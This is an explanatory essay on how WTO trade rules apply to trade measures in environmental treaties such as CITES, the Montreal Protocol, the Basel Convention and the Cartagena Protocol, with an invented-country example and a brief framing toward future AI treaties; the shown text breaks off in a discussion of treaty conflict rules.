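# WTO trade rules and environmental treaties, and what their record predicts for AI safety agreements

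## WTO rules, environmental treaties and the puzzle of the missing lawsuit

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva. Its 166 members have promised one another to keep trade barriers low and to treat each other's goods without favouritism, and a member that thinks another has broken these promises can bring a case. The main promises on goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that became part of WTO law when the organisation opened in 1995.

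Multilateral environmental agreements (environmental treaties) are treaties open to many states whose main purpose is to protect the environment. Under some of them, member states agree to ban or license trade in endangered animals, ozone-depleting chemicals or hazardous waste. According to the WTO's introductory page on the environment, as archived in January 2009, there were about 200 environmental treaties, about 20 of which contained provisions that can affect trade. Brack and Gray (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the WTO*, counted almost 30 with trade measures. The counts probably differ because "trade measure" can mean anything from a duty to report shipments to a full embargo.

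Many governments have therefore signed two sets of promises that seem to conflict. Whether they do also matters outside environmental policy. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous artificial intelligence by treaty might well restrict trade in advanced chips or AI models, and the same WTO rules would apply to those restrictions. Governments have several decades of experience with environmental treaties that raise this problem, yet, surprisingly, no known ruling has involved an actual conflict between the two sets of promises.

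### The GATT rules, applied to a banned solvent

Suppose that Norland, an invented WTO member, bans imports of an industrial solvent because its vapour destroys the ozone layer.

The obvious problem is Article XI, under which members may not maintain "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on imports or exports (GATT, *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 1986). The rule covers quotas and import or export licences as well as outright bans. Its built-in exceptions are narrow, such as a temporary export ban to relieve a food shortage, and none of them helps Norland. The drafters preferred tariffs to bans because tariffs are visible and negotiable, and still let efficient producers sell.

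Norland may avoid Article XI if it also forbids its own factories to make or sell the solvent, because a note to Article III treats a domestic rule enforced on imports at the border as domestic regulation. The ban would then have to meet the national treatment rule, which requires treatment "no less favourable" for imports than for like products made at home. Foreign producers would have little ground for complaint if nobody in Norland may sell the solvent, but much more if Norland's factories still sell it or something that counts as "like" it.

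A WTO case can depend on whether two products are "like" each other. France banned asbestos, and Canada, which exported it, complained that French makers of substitute fibres were getting better treatment. In 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeals tribunal, held that a product's danger to health is relevant to whether it is "like" a safer one, and that Canada had not proved a breach.

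Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, restricts discrimination between foreign countries. Norland must extend any advantage it gives one country's products "immediately and unconditionally" to like products from all WTO members. Article XIII applies the same principle to bans and quotas, so a member that restricts a product from one country must restrict the like product from every other. Suppose Norland joins a treaty to phase out the solvent, and under that treaty it keeps buying limited amounts from other parties but refuses all shipments from countries that stayed out. An even-handed ban might have survived Article III, but this one treats WTO members differently depending on whether they joined another treaty, and on its face it breaches Articles I and XIII.

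### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT, the general exceptions, lists aims that can justify a measure that breaks another GATT rule. According to the trade lawyers Marceau and Wyatt, a measure that meets the article's conditions may deviate from GATT obligations. The government that invokes the exception must show that its measure passes two tests, in order.

First, the measure must fit one of the listed aims, three of which matter here. Paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals", and paragraph (b) covers those necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. To decide whether a ban is necessary, a tribunal weighs how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it and how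 much trade it blocks, and then asks whether the government could reasonably have used something less restrictive. Under (g), it instead looks for a genuine link between the measure and conservation. Norland would probably plead (b) and (g), because the ozone layer protects people from skin cancer and is arguably a resource that can run out.

The measure must then pass the chapeau, the opening paragraph of Article XX, under which the tribunal examines how the government applies the measure rather than its purpose. A government may not apply an otherwise justified measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to disguised protection for its own industry. Japan's trade ministry, METI, describes the exceptions as a balance between members' right to regulate and the risk that they will pass off protectionism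 as conservation.

Good policies can fail at this point, as Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres did. Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones and add to heaps of waste that breed mosquitoes and give off toxic smoke when they burn. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health, but it still ruled against Brazil, in part because Brazil had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur for reasons unrelated to health.

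Norland's exemption for treaty parties looks easier to justify than Brazil's for Mercosur because it relates to the ozone layer, since parties control their production and outsiders may not. But a country that stayed out of the treaty and closed its solvent plants anyway could fairly say that the same conditions prevail there.

Two other WTO agreements apply to narrower kinds of rules. If Norland merely capped the solvent content of paint, or required a warning label, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) would apply. Norland must then not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, and should normally start from international standards where they exist. If Norland limited solvent residues in food, the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) would apply, and Norland would have to base its limit on a scientific risk assessment, or adopt a provisional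 limit while the evidence was incomplete. The WTO has no agreement specifically on the environment, as TESS's *Trade and Environment at the WTO* (2024) notes, so a country has to justify an environmental measure under these general rules.

### How a dispute runs, and what has broken

Only governments can bring WTO cases. A solvent maker that loses its Norland customers has to persuade its own government to act.

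A complaint begins with consultations between the two governments. If they cannot settle, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all WTO members, to set up a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case. The defendant can block the first request but not the second. On 24 November 2026, after failed talks with the United States over additional tariffs, Brazil made its first panel request, and the United States objected.

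The panel writes a report, which becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, or one side appeals. Before 1995 a losing government could block a report by withholding its consent. The United States did so with the second of two GATT reports against its ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, which never took legal effect. A government that loses now gets a reasonable period to change its measure, and reports on its progress. The European Union lost a dispute over genetically modified crops in 2006 and was still filing such reports in July 2026. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Indonesia has sought to retaliate against the EU, over the EU's objection, according to EEAS's *EU Statements made at the regular Dispute Settlement Body meeting* (2026), a record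 from the EU's diplomatic service.

The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since 11 December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until too few of its seven seats were filled. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that in late November Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. The United States says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

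A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a tribunal that cannot sit, which leaves the panel's report neither binding nor overturned. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The head of the WTO's legal division said there had been 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). The United States did this itself in February 2026, when it appealed a panel ruling against some of its clean-energy tax credits at the same meeting where it blocked the appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

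In 2020 some WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants send appeals between themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, and treat the outcome as binding. Cambodia's accession brought the arrangement to 62 members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom belong, but the United States does not. The arrangement works only when both sides of a dispute are members, so whether Norland would have to obey a ruling against its solvent ban now depends on which country sues.

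Governments still bring WTO disputes, but fewer than before the 2019 breakdown. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) counts 55 new cases between the breakdown and October 2026, or about eight a year. The WTO numbers its disputes consecutively and has passed 640, which implies well over twenty a year before the breakdown. If a government has not challenged a measure since 2019, that therefore tells us less than it would have earlier, when a win was worth more.

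### What a treaty asks for, and from whom

The strength of Norland's defence depends on how far the environmental treaty commits it to the ban. The defence is strongest when the treaty requires the ban, so that Norland would break the treaty by letting the solvent in. Many governments have then agreed that this particular restriction is needed, which is decent evidence of necessity and makes it harder to argue that the ban is disguised protection. The defence is weaker when the treaty permits a ban without requiring one, as when each importing country can refuse a shipment after receiving notice of it. It is weakest when the treaty only sets a goal, such as less ozone loss, and leaves each state to choose its own means. The ban is then Norland's own policy, even if the goal came from the treaty, and a tribunal will want to know why Norland chose a ban.

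The EU's carbon border levy is a charge on the emissions embodied in certain imports. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* describes its purpose as preventing "carbon leakage" (the movement of polluting production abroad) to further the Paris Agreement on climate change. Russia asked for a WTO panel against the levy in July 2026, and the EU objected, as EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) records. Because the Paris Agreement does not require any country to tax imports, any ruling in that case would be on a measure the EU chose for itself.

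The other distinction is between parties, the states that have joined the treaty, and non-parties. Restricting trade between parties is the easier case, because a government that has agreed to a solvent ban has weak grounds to complain when Norland applies it. According to the WTO's page, such disputes are widely considered unlikely, though the question is not completely settled. If both sides of a dispute have signed the treaty, the WTO's environment committee wants them to try the treaty's own procedures first.

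The committee worried more about disputes with non-parties, which never agreed to the treaty's trade measures and, according to the same page, have no forum but the WTO. Yet treaty drafters have practical reasons for aiming trade measures at non-parties. If Norland and its partners close their solvent plants, a factory in a country outside the treaty can expand and sell to their former customers, and the ozone layer is no better off. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, argued in a brief that such measures may be necessary because non-signatories might otherwise undermine the treaty or gain an unfair commercial advantage. WTO members later left disputes with non-parties out of their negotiations. At Doha in 2001 they agreed to negotiate over "specific trade obligations" in environmental treaties, but only over how WTO rules apply "as among parties" to the treaty, as the WTO's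 *Compilation of Submissions under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Declaration* shows.

### The missing lawsuit

On this analysis, a trade ban that a treaty requires against non-parties should have drawn a complaint long ago. It breaches Article I on its face, its defence under Article XX is plausible but uncertain, and the injured country has somewhere to bring a complaint. But according to the WTO's page, no member had yet challenged any trade action taken under an environmental treaty, in either the GATT or the WTO.

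That statement is at least seventeen years old. The literature since then reports no WTO ruling against a measure that an environmental treaty requires, and none of the cases described above is one. For the later years, though, the claim rests on the absence of a reported counterexample, which is weaker evidence than a check of every dispute on the WTO's list. The claim also covers only measures that a treaty requires. Governments have lost cases over environmental measures they designed themselves, the best known being a US ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles. The lack of rulings against treaty-required measures has three main explanations, which have very different implications.

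One explanation is that governments do not sue because trade law accommodates the treaties and they expect to lose. Asmelash (2022), in *The WTO DSS as Forum for Climate Litigation*, credits the Appellate Body with helping to create or maintain governments' room to pursue environmental aims. In the shrimp case itself, the judges made a point of adding that states should act together, through treaties if they like, to protect endangered species. But these encouraging remarks come from cases about national measures, and no tribunal has had to apply them to a treaty ban on a country that has not joined and objects.

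Another explanation is that trade law deters governments before any dispute arises. Deere Birkbeck (2016), in *20 Years of Debate on Environment, Trade and Sustainable Development*, recounts that when the WTO opened, environmental groups warned that its disputes could "chill" regulation. If they were right, the treaties most likely to provoke a lawsuit are the ones that negotiators watered down or never wrote. Eckersley, in *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, still saw cause for serious concern after the shrimp ruling and considered new institutions that would give environmental treaties more freedom. The campaign group Public Citizen counts only two successful uses of the general exceptions, neither of them a health defence. That count must leave out the asbestos case, in which the Appellate Body found no breach but also agreed that the ban was necessary to protect health.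 Even if the count is unfair, it could still deter a negotiator who believed it. Deere Birkbeck also finds that many environmental advocates concede that some of their worst fears did not come true. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a rule that nobody proposed is hard to notice.

The remaining explanation is that countries with a grievance had other reasons not to sue. There may be few such countries: OECD's *Trade measures in multilateral environmental agreements* looked at three treaties that nearly every state had joined, which leaves hardly any outsiders to complain. The lost trade may be small, or joining the treaty may be easier than fighting it. Governments also drop cases for reasons that have little to do with the law. Mexico won the first tuna case but chose not to press for the report's adoption, preferring to talk to Washington directly. The EU suspended a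 case against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia let one of its own against the EU lapse. All these reasons would carry less weight if a treaty left out a large exporting country with a valuable industry to protect.

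## What four environmental treaties require of trade

Most of the argument about trade law and the environment concerns four treaties: CITES on wildlife, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, and the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. The treaties differ greatly in how they treat countries that have not joined. Non-members can sell wildlife to CITES members on nearly the same terms as members do, while members of the Basel Convention must normally refuse waste from non-members.

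The wording of the treaties shows where their duties conflict with GATT rules on paper. It doesn't show whether anyone acts on those conflicts, because the texts don't record which shipments customs offices stopped or which exporters complained to their governments. It does help identify where a lawsuit could have arisen but hasn't, since only some of the clauses give a country outside the treaty much to sue over.

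### CITES: permits for wildlife

The oldest of the four is the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973). It covers animals and plants, alive or dead, and recognisable parts such as tusks and skins. Parties sort species into three lists, called appendices, and the paperwork for a shipment depends on which list the species is on.

Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction. If a zoo in Norland, the invented WTO member with the solvent ban, wants to import an Appendix I ape, Norland's scientific authority must advise that the import will not harm the survival of the species and check that the zoo can house the animal. Norland's permit office, the management authority, must be satisfied that nobody will use the ape for "primarily commercial purposes". Norland must grant an import permit before the exporting country can grant an export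 permit. The exporting country's scientists must also advise that the export will not harm the survival of the species, and its permit office must check that nobody broke local wildlife law to obtain the ape. The export permit lasts six months and covers one consignment, and Norland cancels it on arrival.

The commercial-purposes test effectively bans commercial trade in wild Appendix I species. Breeders face looser rules, because an Appendix I animal bred in captivity for commercial purposes counts as an Appendix II animal.

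Appendix II is for species that could become threatened if nobody controlled the trade. A shipment needs only an export permit, which the importing country checks, so commercial trade can continue. Appendix III is for species that one country protects at home and wants other countries to help protect. *CITES CoP20*, a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, counts more than 1,000 species in Appendix I, more than 39,000 in Appendix II and more than 500 in Appendix III. CITES is therefore a licensing system for the great majority of its species. Article XI of the GATT covers licences as well as bans, so refusing a permit under any of the appendices would still need an exception.

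The CITES rules for non-parties are lenient. Under Article X, a party may accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party if it substantially conforms to what parties must produce. A non-party that checks its exports properly can therefore trade much as a party does, and has little ground to complain of discrimination. But acceptance is optional, so a party could accept one non-party's papers and refuse another's, which could be discriminatory. Few non-parties remain, since the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service counts 184 countries and the European Union as parties.

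CITES parties add species to Appendices I and II by a two-thirds vote. A party that loses the vote has 90 days to enter a reservation. The others then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation.

CITES sets minimum restrictions, and Article XIV preserves each party's right to adopt stricter domestic measures, up to complete prohibition, and to restrict trade in species that CITES does not list. A government uses this right when it bans all ivory, including ivory that CITES would allow. But Article XIV only prevents CITES from removing the right, and the GATT may still limit it. The same article leaves intact parties' obligations under treaties on "other aspects of trade". It is arguable whether the GATT is such a treaty. The article's examples are customs, public health and quarantine rules, which suggests that the drafters had narrower agreements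 in mind.

Each party to CITES must penalise illegal trade or possession in its domestic law, and provide for the confiscation or return of illegal specimens. The treaty is much vaguer about what happens to a party that fails to do this. Under Article XIII the secretariat raises the problem with the government concerned, and the conference of all parties may then make "whatever recommendations it deems appropriate". The parties have built a system of trade sanctions on this phrase. For example, under the rules for species moved to Appendix II, the Standing Committee, which acts for the parties between conferences, may recommend that everyone stop trading in a species with a party that breaks its quotas. A later CITES committee paper mentions four plant cases in which a suspension had lasted more than two years.

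Laos was under a suspension of this kind from 2023 because it had failed to act against trafficking networks or regulate its tiger and bear bile farms. The committee lifted the suspension on 4 November 2026, citing significant progress, according to UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* (2026), which relays Mongabay's reporting. Laos must still meet extra conditions before it resumes exports of live macaques for biomedical research, including annual quotas for three breeding facilities. A party that refused Laotian wildlife during the suspension was following a recommendation, so it could not have told a WTO panel that the treaty required the refusal. Laos is a WTO member and had at least an arguable claim, but it dealt with the suspension by satisfying the committee.

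### The Montreal Protocol: a ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It is the nearest real counterpart to the treaty behind Norland's solvent ban. Parties still trade the chemicals with one another during the phase-out, but they must license imports and exports, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains. The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so every imported tonne uses up part of an allowance that shrinks over time.

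Article 4 sets the rules for trade with non-parties, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) page *Article 4* has the current text. Each party had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, and exports to non-parties as of 1 January 1993. Later amendments added other groups on later dates. The 1987 version on UNEP's site banned exports to non-parties only by developing countries that had longer to comply. Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, once the parties have agreed a list. Parties must discourage the export of production technology to non-parties, and must give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals is exempt.

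A country outside the treaty therefore loses its suppliers, its export customers and most help in building its own plants. On paper, the bans breach Articles I, XI and XIII of the GATT, as Norland's would.

The drafters provided for a country that does not join but closes its solvent plants anyway, which was the awkward case for Norland under the chapeau. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted the data to prove it. The discrimination then depends more on what a country does about the ozone layer than on whether it has joined. A WTO tribunal would probably count this heavily in a party's favour. A non-party could still object that the parties judge its compliance at a meeting where it has no vote.

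Article 4 gave the parties until 1 January 1994 to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. Such a restriction would have targeted process and production methods, meaning how a good is made rather than what the finished good is like. Restrictions of this kind are harder to defend under trade law. UNEP's *Decision V/17* records that in 1993 the parties found a restriction "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical panel to review the matter regularly. The decision gives no reasons, but an obvious practical one is that a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs.

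A party that falls behind its own schedule usually gets advice and money first. The meeting of the parties can also issue a caution or suspend the party's privileges under the protocol, including trade privileges. One trade penalty applies automatically to a party that cannot stop making a chemical for its home market by the phase-out date. That party must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed stocks of the chemical, except for destruction, under an article reproduced in the University of Oregon's collection of environmental agreements.

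All 198 possible parties have joined the protocol, so its original trade bans no longer apply to any country. A new ban, on trade in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), will probably apply to some countries from 2033. HFCs are coolants that replaced CFCs and that warm the climate without damaging the ozone layer, and the parties agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The HFC ban starts on 1 January 2033 if at least seventy parties have ratified the amendment, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing, counts 173 ratifications. Article 4 treats a country as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so the ban would currently apply to 25 members of the protocol. They have more than six years to ratify, which may be enough time for all of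 them to avoid the ban.

### The Basel Convention: consent between parties, refusal for the rest

The Basel Convention of 1989 followed scandals in which companies from rich countries dumped toxic waste in Africa. It covers hazardous waste and "other wastes", which originally meant household rubbish and the ash from burning it.

The convention controls waste shipments mainly through prior informed consent. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a policy brief, quotes the convention's requirement that the exporting state notify the states concerned in writing or make the exporter do so. The importing state can consent, attach conditions, ask for more information or refuse. The exporting state must hold the shipment until it has written consent and confirmation that a contract provides for environmentally sound management of the waste. If the contract cannot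 be completed and nobody can find another sound way to dispose of the waste, the exporting state must take it back, normally within 90 days. A party can also ban waste imports altogether, and other parties must respect the ban. The convention permits a party to refuse waste from other parties but usually does not require it to.

The Basel Convention's rule for non-parties is much stricter. Under Article 4(5), a party may not allow waste covered by the convention to be exported to a non-party or imported from one, even if both countries consent. The only exception is Article 11, which lets a party make a separate agreement with a non-party if its terms are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The United States, which signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, relies on this exception. It trades waste destined for recycling with other rich countries under an OECD arrangement,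 and has bilateral agreements with Canada and Mexico. The exception is less generous than the Montreal Protocol's, because a non-party with excellent waste laws still can't trade covered waste with a party until they have an agreement.

The Ban Amendment, adopted in 1995 and in force since December 2019, restricts trade among the parties themselves. OECD countries, the European Union and Liechtenstein, if they have ratified it, must not export hazardous waste to any country outside that group, even for recycling and even if the importing government wants it. A country with a modern smelter that would like to buy old batteries might well resent this. It could argue that the same conditions prevail in its smelter as in a German one, and that the ban discriminates based on whether a country is on a list. This could lead to a dispute between two parties to the treaty, which most commentators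 thought unlikely. A buyer that had itself ratified the amendment would have a weak basis for bringing such a dispute.

Later amendments widened the convention's scope without changing its rules. In 2019 the parties agreed to new categories for plastic waste, which took effect in January 2021. The consent system now covers hazardous plastic waste and nearly all other kinds, such as mixed or dirty plastic, but mostly excludes clean, sorted plastic bound for recycling. A 2022 amendment extended the system to electronic waste, hazardous or not, from January 2025. Each addition also enlarged the ban on trade with non-parties. American recyclers had been shipping mixed plastic as an ordinary commodity, but from 2021 most Basel parties outside the OECD had to refuse it. Some campaigners would go further. The policy brief, for example, recommends that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning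 imports of plastic materials and products, as well as waste, from any non-party.

Parties must treat illegal waste traffic as a crime. If the exporter is at fault, the exporting state has to take the waste back within 30 days, or ensure its disposal if returning it is impracticable. A committee helps parties that struggle to comply, but it cannot order other parties to stop trading with them. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 191 parties to the Basel Convention and 173 to the Cartagena Protocol.

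### The Cartagena Protocol: decisions under uncertainty

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms, which are living things with new combinations of genes created through modern biotechnology. It covers the seeds of a modified crop but not flour or oil made from that crop.

The strictest procedure, advance informed agreement, applies to the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The exporter or its government notifies the importing party, which has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide. The importing party must base its decision on a risk assessment and can require the exporter to carry out or pay for one. It can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, or ask for more information or time, and its failure to respond does not count as consent.

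Bulk grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade by volume, follows a simpler procedure. A government that approves a crop for domestic use must post the decision in a shared online database within 15 days, and importing parties apply their own laws.

The most contested provision, Article 10(6), provides that lack of scientific certainty about an organism's possible harm "shall not prevent" a party from deciding on the import so as to avoid or reduce the harm. The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures also lets governments act on incomplete evidence, but they must then seek better evidence and review the provisional measure within a reasonable time. The protocol sets no such deadline. A party that banned a maize seed in 2010 on thin evidence and did nothing more might therefore comply with the protocol but breach the WTO agreement. It could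 satisfy both by seeking new evidence and reviewing the ban, because the protocol never obliges a party to keep a product out on uncertain evidence.

The Cartagena Protocol's text gives non-parties little ground for complaint. Under Article 24, trade with them must be consistent with the protocol's objective, and parties may make separate agreements with them. This matters because the United States, a very large exporter of modified maize and soybeans, is not a party. Only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parent treaty, can join the protocol, and the United States has never ratified the convention. In practice, an American seed company goes through the same procedure that the importing country applies to everyone. If a shipment breaks the importing party's biosafety law, that party can ask the party of origin to remove or destroy it at its own expense. A committee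 helps parties that fail to meet their obligations, and the parties' joint meeting can caution one that repeatedly fails to comply.

The drafters knew that the protocol would overlap with WTO law, and they addressed this in three paragraphs of the preamble. According to the first, trade and environment agreements should be "mutually supportive". In the second, the parties emphasise that the protocol should not be read as changing their rights and obligations under existing agreements. This is a savings clause, a clause on how one treaty relates to rights and duties under others, and here it favours the WTO. The third adds that the savings clause is "not intended to subordinate" the protocol to other agreements. An exporter's lawyer can quote the second paragraph and the importing country's lawyer can quote the third, and neither can easily rebut the other. The three paragraphs read like a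 compromise between governments that could not agree on which treaty should prevail.

The WTO secretariat has a matrix for negotiators that compares the trade measures, compliance procedures and rules on non-parties in many environmental treaties. The main differences among these four are as follows.

| Treaty | What it controls | Trade with non-parties | Parties | United States a party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
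| CITES | Listed wild animals and plants, through permits | Parties may accept comparable documents | 185 | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals, products that contain them, and HFCs | Parties must ban it, unless they find the non-party in full compliance; the HFC ban starts in 2033 | 198 | Yes |
| Basel Convention | Hazardous and household waste, most mixed plastic and electronic waste, through prior consent | Parties must ban it, unless an Article 11 agreement covers it | 191 | No |
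| Cartagena Protocol | Living modified organisms, through prior decisions on import | Parties may allow it if it is consistent with the protocol's objective | 173 | No |

Of the four treaties, the Basel Convention is the most likely to have led to a WTO dispute. It requires its members to ban trade in hazardous waste with non-members, and the main non-member, the United States, is a large exporter that has brought many WTO cases.

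### A container of American plastic

Suppose a recycling firm in California sells a container of mixed, unwashed plastic to a buyer in Norland. Norland is a party to the Basel Convention but not an OECD member, and it has no waste agreement with the United States.

Norland's customs office first has to classify the plastic. If it were clean, sorted bottles for recycling, the Basel Convention would probably not apply and the container could go through. Mixed, dirty plastic has been among the convention's "other wastes" since 2021. The seller's country, the United States, is not a party to the convention and no Article 11 agreement exists, so Article 4(5) obliges Norland to refuse the container, even if the buyer has a good plant and Norland's environment ministry would consent. The United States has no duty under the convention to stop the firm from shipping or to take the container back.

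The refusal is a prohibition on an import, which Article XI of the GATT forbids. Norland would have difficulty arguing that waste is not a product, because somebody is paying for the plastic and customs tariffs have a heading for plastic scrap. It also cannot present the refusal as a domestic rule applied at the border, as it could with the solvent, because its own recyclers buy and sell mixed plastic every day. The refusal raises a further problem under Articles I and XIII, because an identical container from Thailand, a Basel party, could enter with Norland's consent, while the American one cannot enter at all.

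Norland would have a reasonable defence under the health exception, Article XX(b). People burn or dump plastic that nobody can recycle, and the smoke and runoff make their neighbours ill. The treaty that requires the refusal has 191 parties, which is good evidence that Norland did not invent the risk to help its own recyclers. The Brazilian tyre case helps too, because the Appellate Body accepted an import ban as necessary even though the European Union argued that Brazil could manage its old tyres better. Norland could also invoke paragraph (g), on exhaustible natural resources. A WTO panel accepted clean air as such a resource in 1996, but Norland would have to show that it restricts its own plastic waste as well.

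The United States would answer that Norland already uses a less restrictive method for Thailand. Norland could require notice of American shipments too, inspect the buyer's plant and refuse any container it disliked. Norland's best reply is that consent protects it less when no government is responsible for the shipment. If the Thai deal goes wrong, Thailand must take the plastic back, whereas with an American shipment Norland could only pursue a private firm in California. The United States could then propose that the firm post a bond to cover the cost of return. A bond would not replace everything an exporting government does under the convention, such as prosecuting traffickers, but it would weaken Norland's argument that only a ban would work.

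The same facts would be relevant under the chapeau, because plastic from California is no more dangerous than the same plastic from the other exporting country. Norland would have to show that conditions in the two countries differ in a way that matters to health, and the duty to take waste back is again its strongest point. Its refusal of American plastic would look fair if it had offered the United States an agreement under Article 11 and the United States had declined. The refusal would look arbitrary, much as Brazil's exemption for its Mercosur partners did, if Norland had signed such an agreement with another non-party and ignored American requests. Norland probably has the better case, but it could still lose.

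Neither treaty indicates whether Washington would bring the case. One container of dirty plastic is worth very little, and the firm could avoid the ban by washing and sorting the next one. If Washington sued and won before a panel, Norland could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and go on refusing the plastic.

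## Legal theory: which treaty prevails, and whether WTO panels may apply outside law

When Norland turned away the container of American plastic, its lawyers argued entirely from the GATT and used the Basel Convention only as evidence that the refusal was reasonable. They could have made the bolder argument that Norland's duty under the Basel Convention overrides its duty under the GATT, so the panel need not consider the general exceptions. This defence works only if the law of treaties ranks the Basel duty above the GATT duty and a WTO panel may apply that ranking. Scholars disagree about both points, and WTO tribunals have only partly settled them.

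International law has no constitution that ranks the GATT above or below environmental treaties. Khanum (2011), in *Trade and Environment*, writes that none of the agreements "inherently takes precedence in the event of a conflict". The usual explanation, set out in Pauwelyn's *The Role of Public International Law in the WTO*, is that treaties bind states because states consent to them, so a promise made at the UN Environment Programme has the same rank as one made at the WTO. The main exceptions are the UN Charter and a few peremptory norms, such as the ban on slavery, which void any treaty that contradicts them. For everything else, lawyers rely on general rules about conflicts between treaties, and they first have to agree on what counts as a conflict.

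### Two meanings of "conflict"

In the narrow sense, two norms conflict only if they impose obligations that a state cannot both meet. *Conflicts of Norms and Conflicts of Jurisdictions* (Marceau 2001) sets three conditions for such a conflict: the same two states must have accepted both obligations, the obligations must cover the same subject, and they must exclude each other. The Appellate Body used the narrow definition in 1998 in a dispute over Mexican cement, although it was comparing two WTO provisions rather than two treaties. In the broad sense, an obligation can also conflict with a permission, as when one treaty forbids what another expressly allows. A WTO panel used the broad definition in 1997 in a dispute over Europe's banana imports.

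The definition of conflict can decide a case. Suppose the GATT forbids a country to block a shipment of waste and a later treaty gives it the right to refuse the shipment. The country can obey both treaties by accepting the waste. Under the narrow definition there is therefore no conflict, so the GATT duty applies and the right has no effect. Pauwelyn objects that duties would then always prevail over rights, even rights that the same governments later deliberately negotiated. Marceau prefers the narrow definition because a broad one would let tribunals set aside more of what governments have agreed. She would protect explicit rights by letting a specific provision prevail over a general one.

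Most of the clashes between the GATT and the four treaties are between a duty under the GATT and a permission under the other treaty. A Basel party may refuse waste from another party but usually need not. A Cartagena party may prohibit a modified seed, and a CITES party may adopt stricter rules than CITES requires. In each case a government could satisfy both treaties by letting the goods in.

Fewer provisions actually require states to block trade. The main ones are the CITES rules on commercial trade in Appendix I species, the Montreal and Basel bans on trade with non-parties, and the Basel Ban Amendment. Even these conflict with the GATT in the narrow sense only if the general exceptions in Article XX fail to excuse them. *Fragmentation Can of Worms* (2008), a post on a trade-law blog, asked readers to list strict conflicts between WTO law and other treaties, excluding cases where an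 exception in one treaty makes room for the other, as with the Montreal Protocol. On this view, a strict conflict over the ozone bans would arise only after a tribunal had rejected the Article XX defence, and no tribunal has had occasion to do so.

### Three states, two treaties

Suppose A, B and C are WTO members. A and B have also joined a treaty that obliges its parties to ban imports of a dangerous chemical from everyone, including each other. C has not joined the treaty. A turns away shipments of the chemical from B and C, and both complain. B complains because its new government has changed its mind about the treaty.

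The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers this situation. Many of its rules also bind non-members as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. Between A and B, which have joined both treaties, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible. Between A and C, only the treaty that both have joined applies, which is the WTO treaty. A therefore owes C an open market for the chemical and owes B a ban on it. If A admits C's shipments, it breaks its promise to B, and Article 30 leaves A responsible for that breach.

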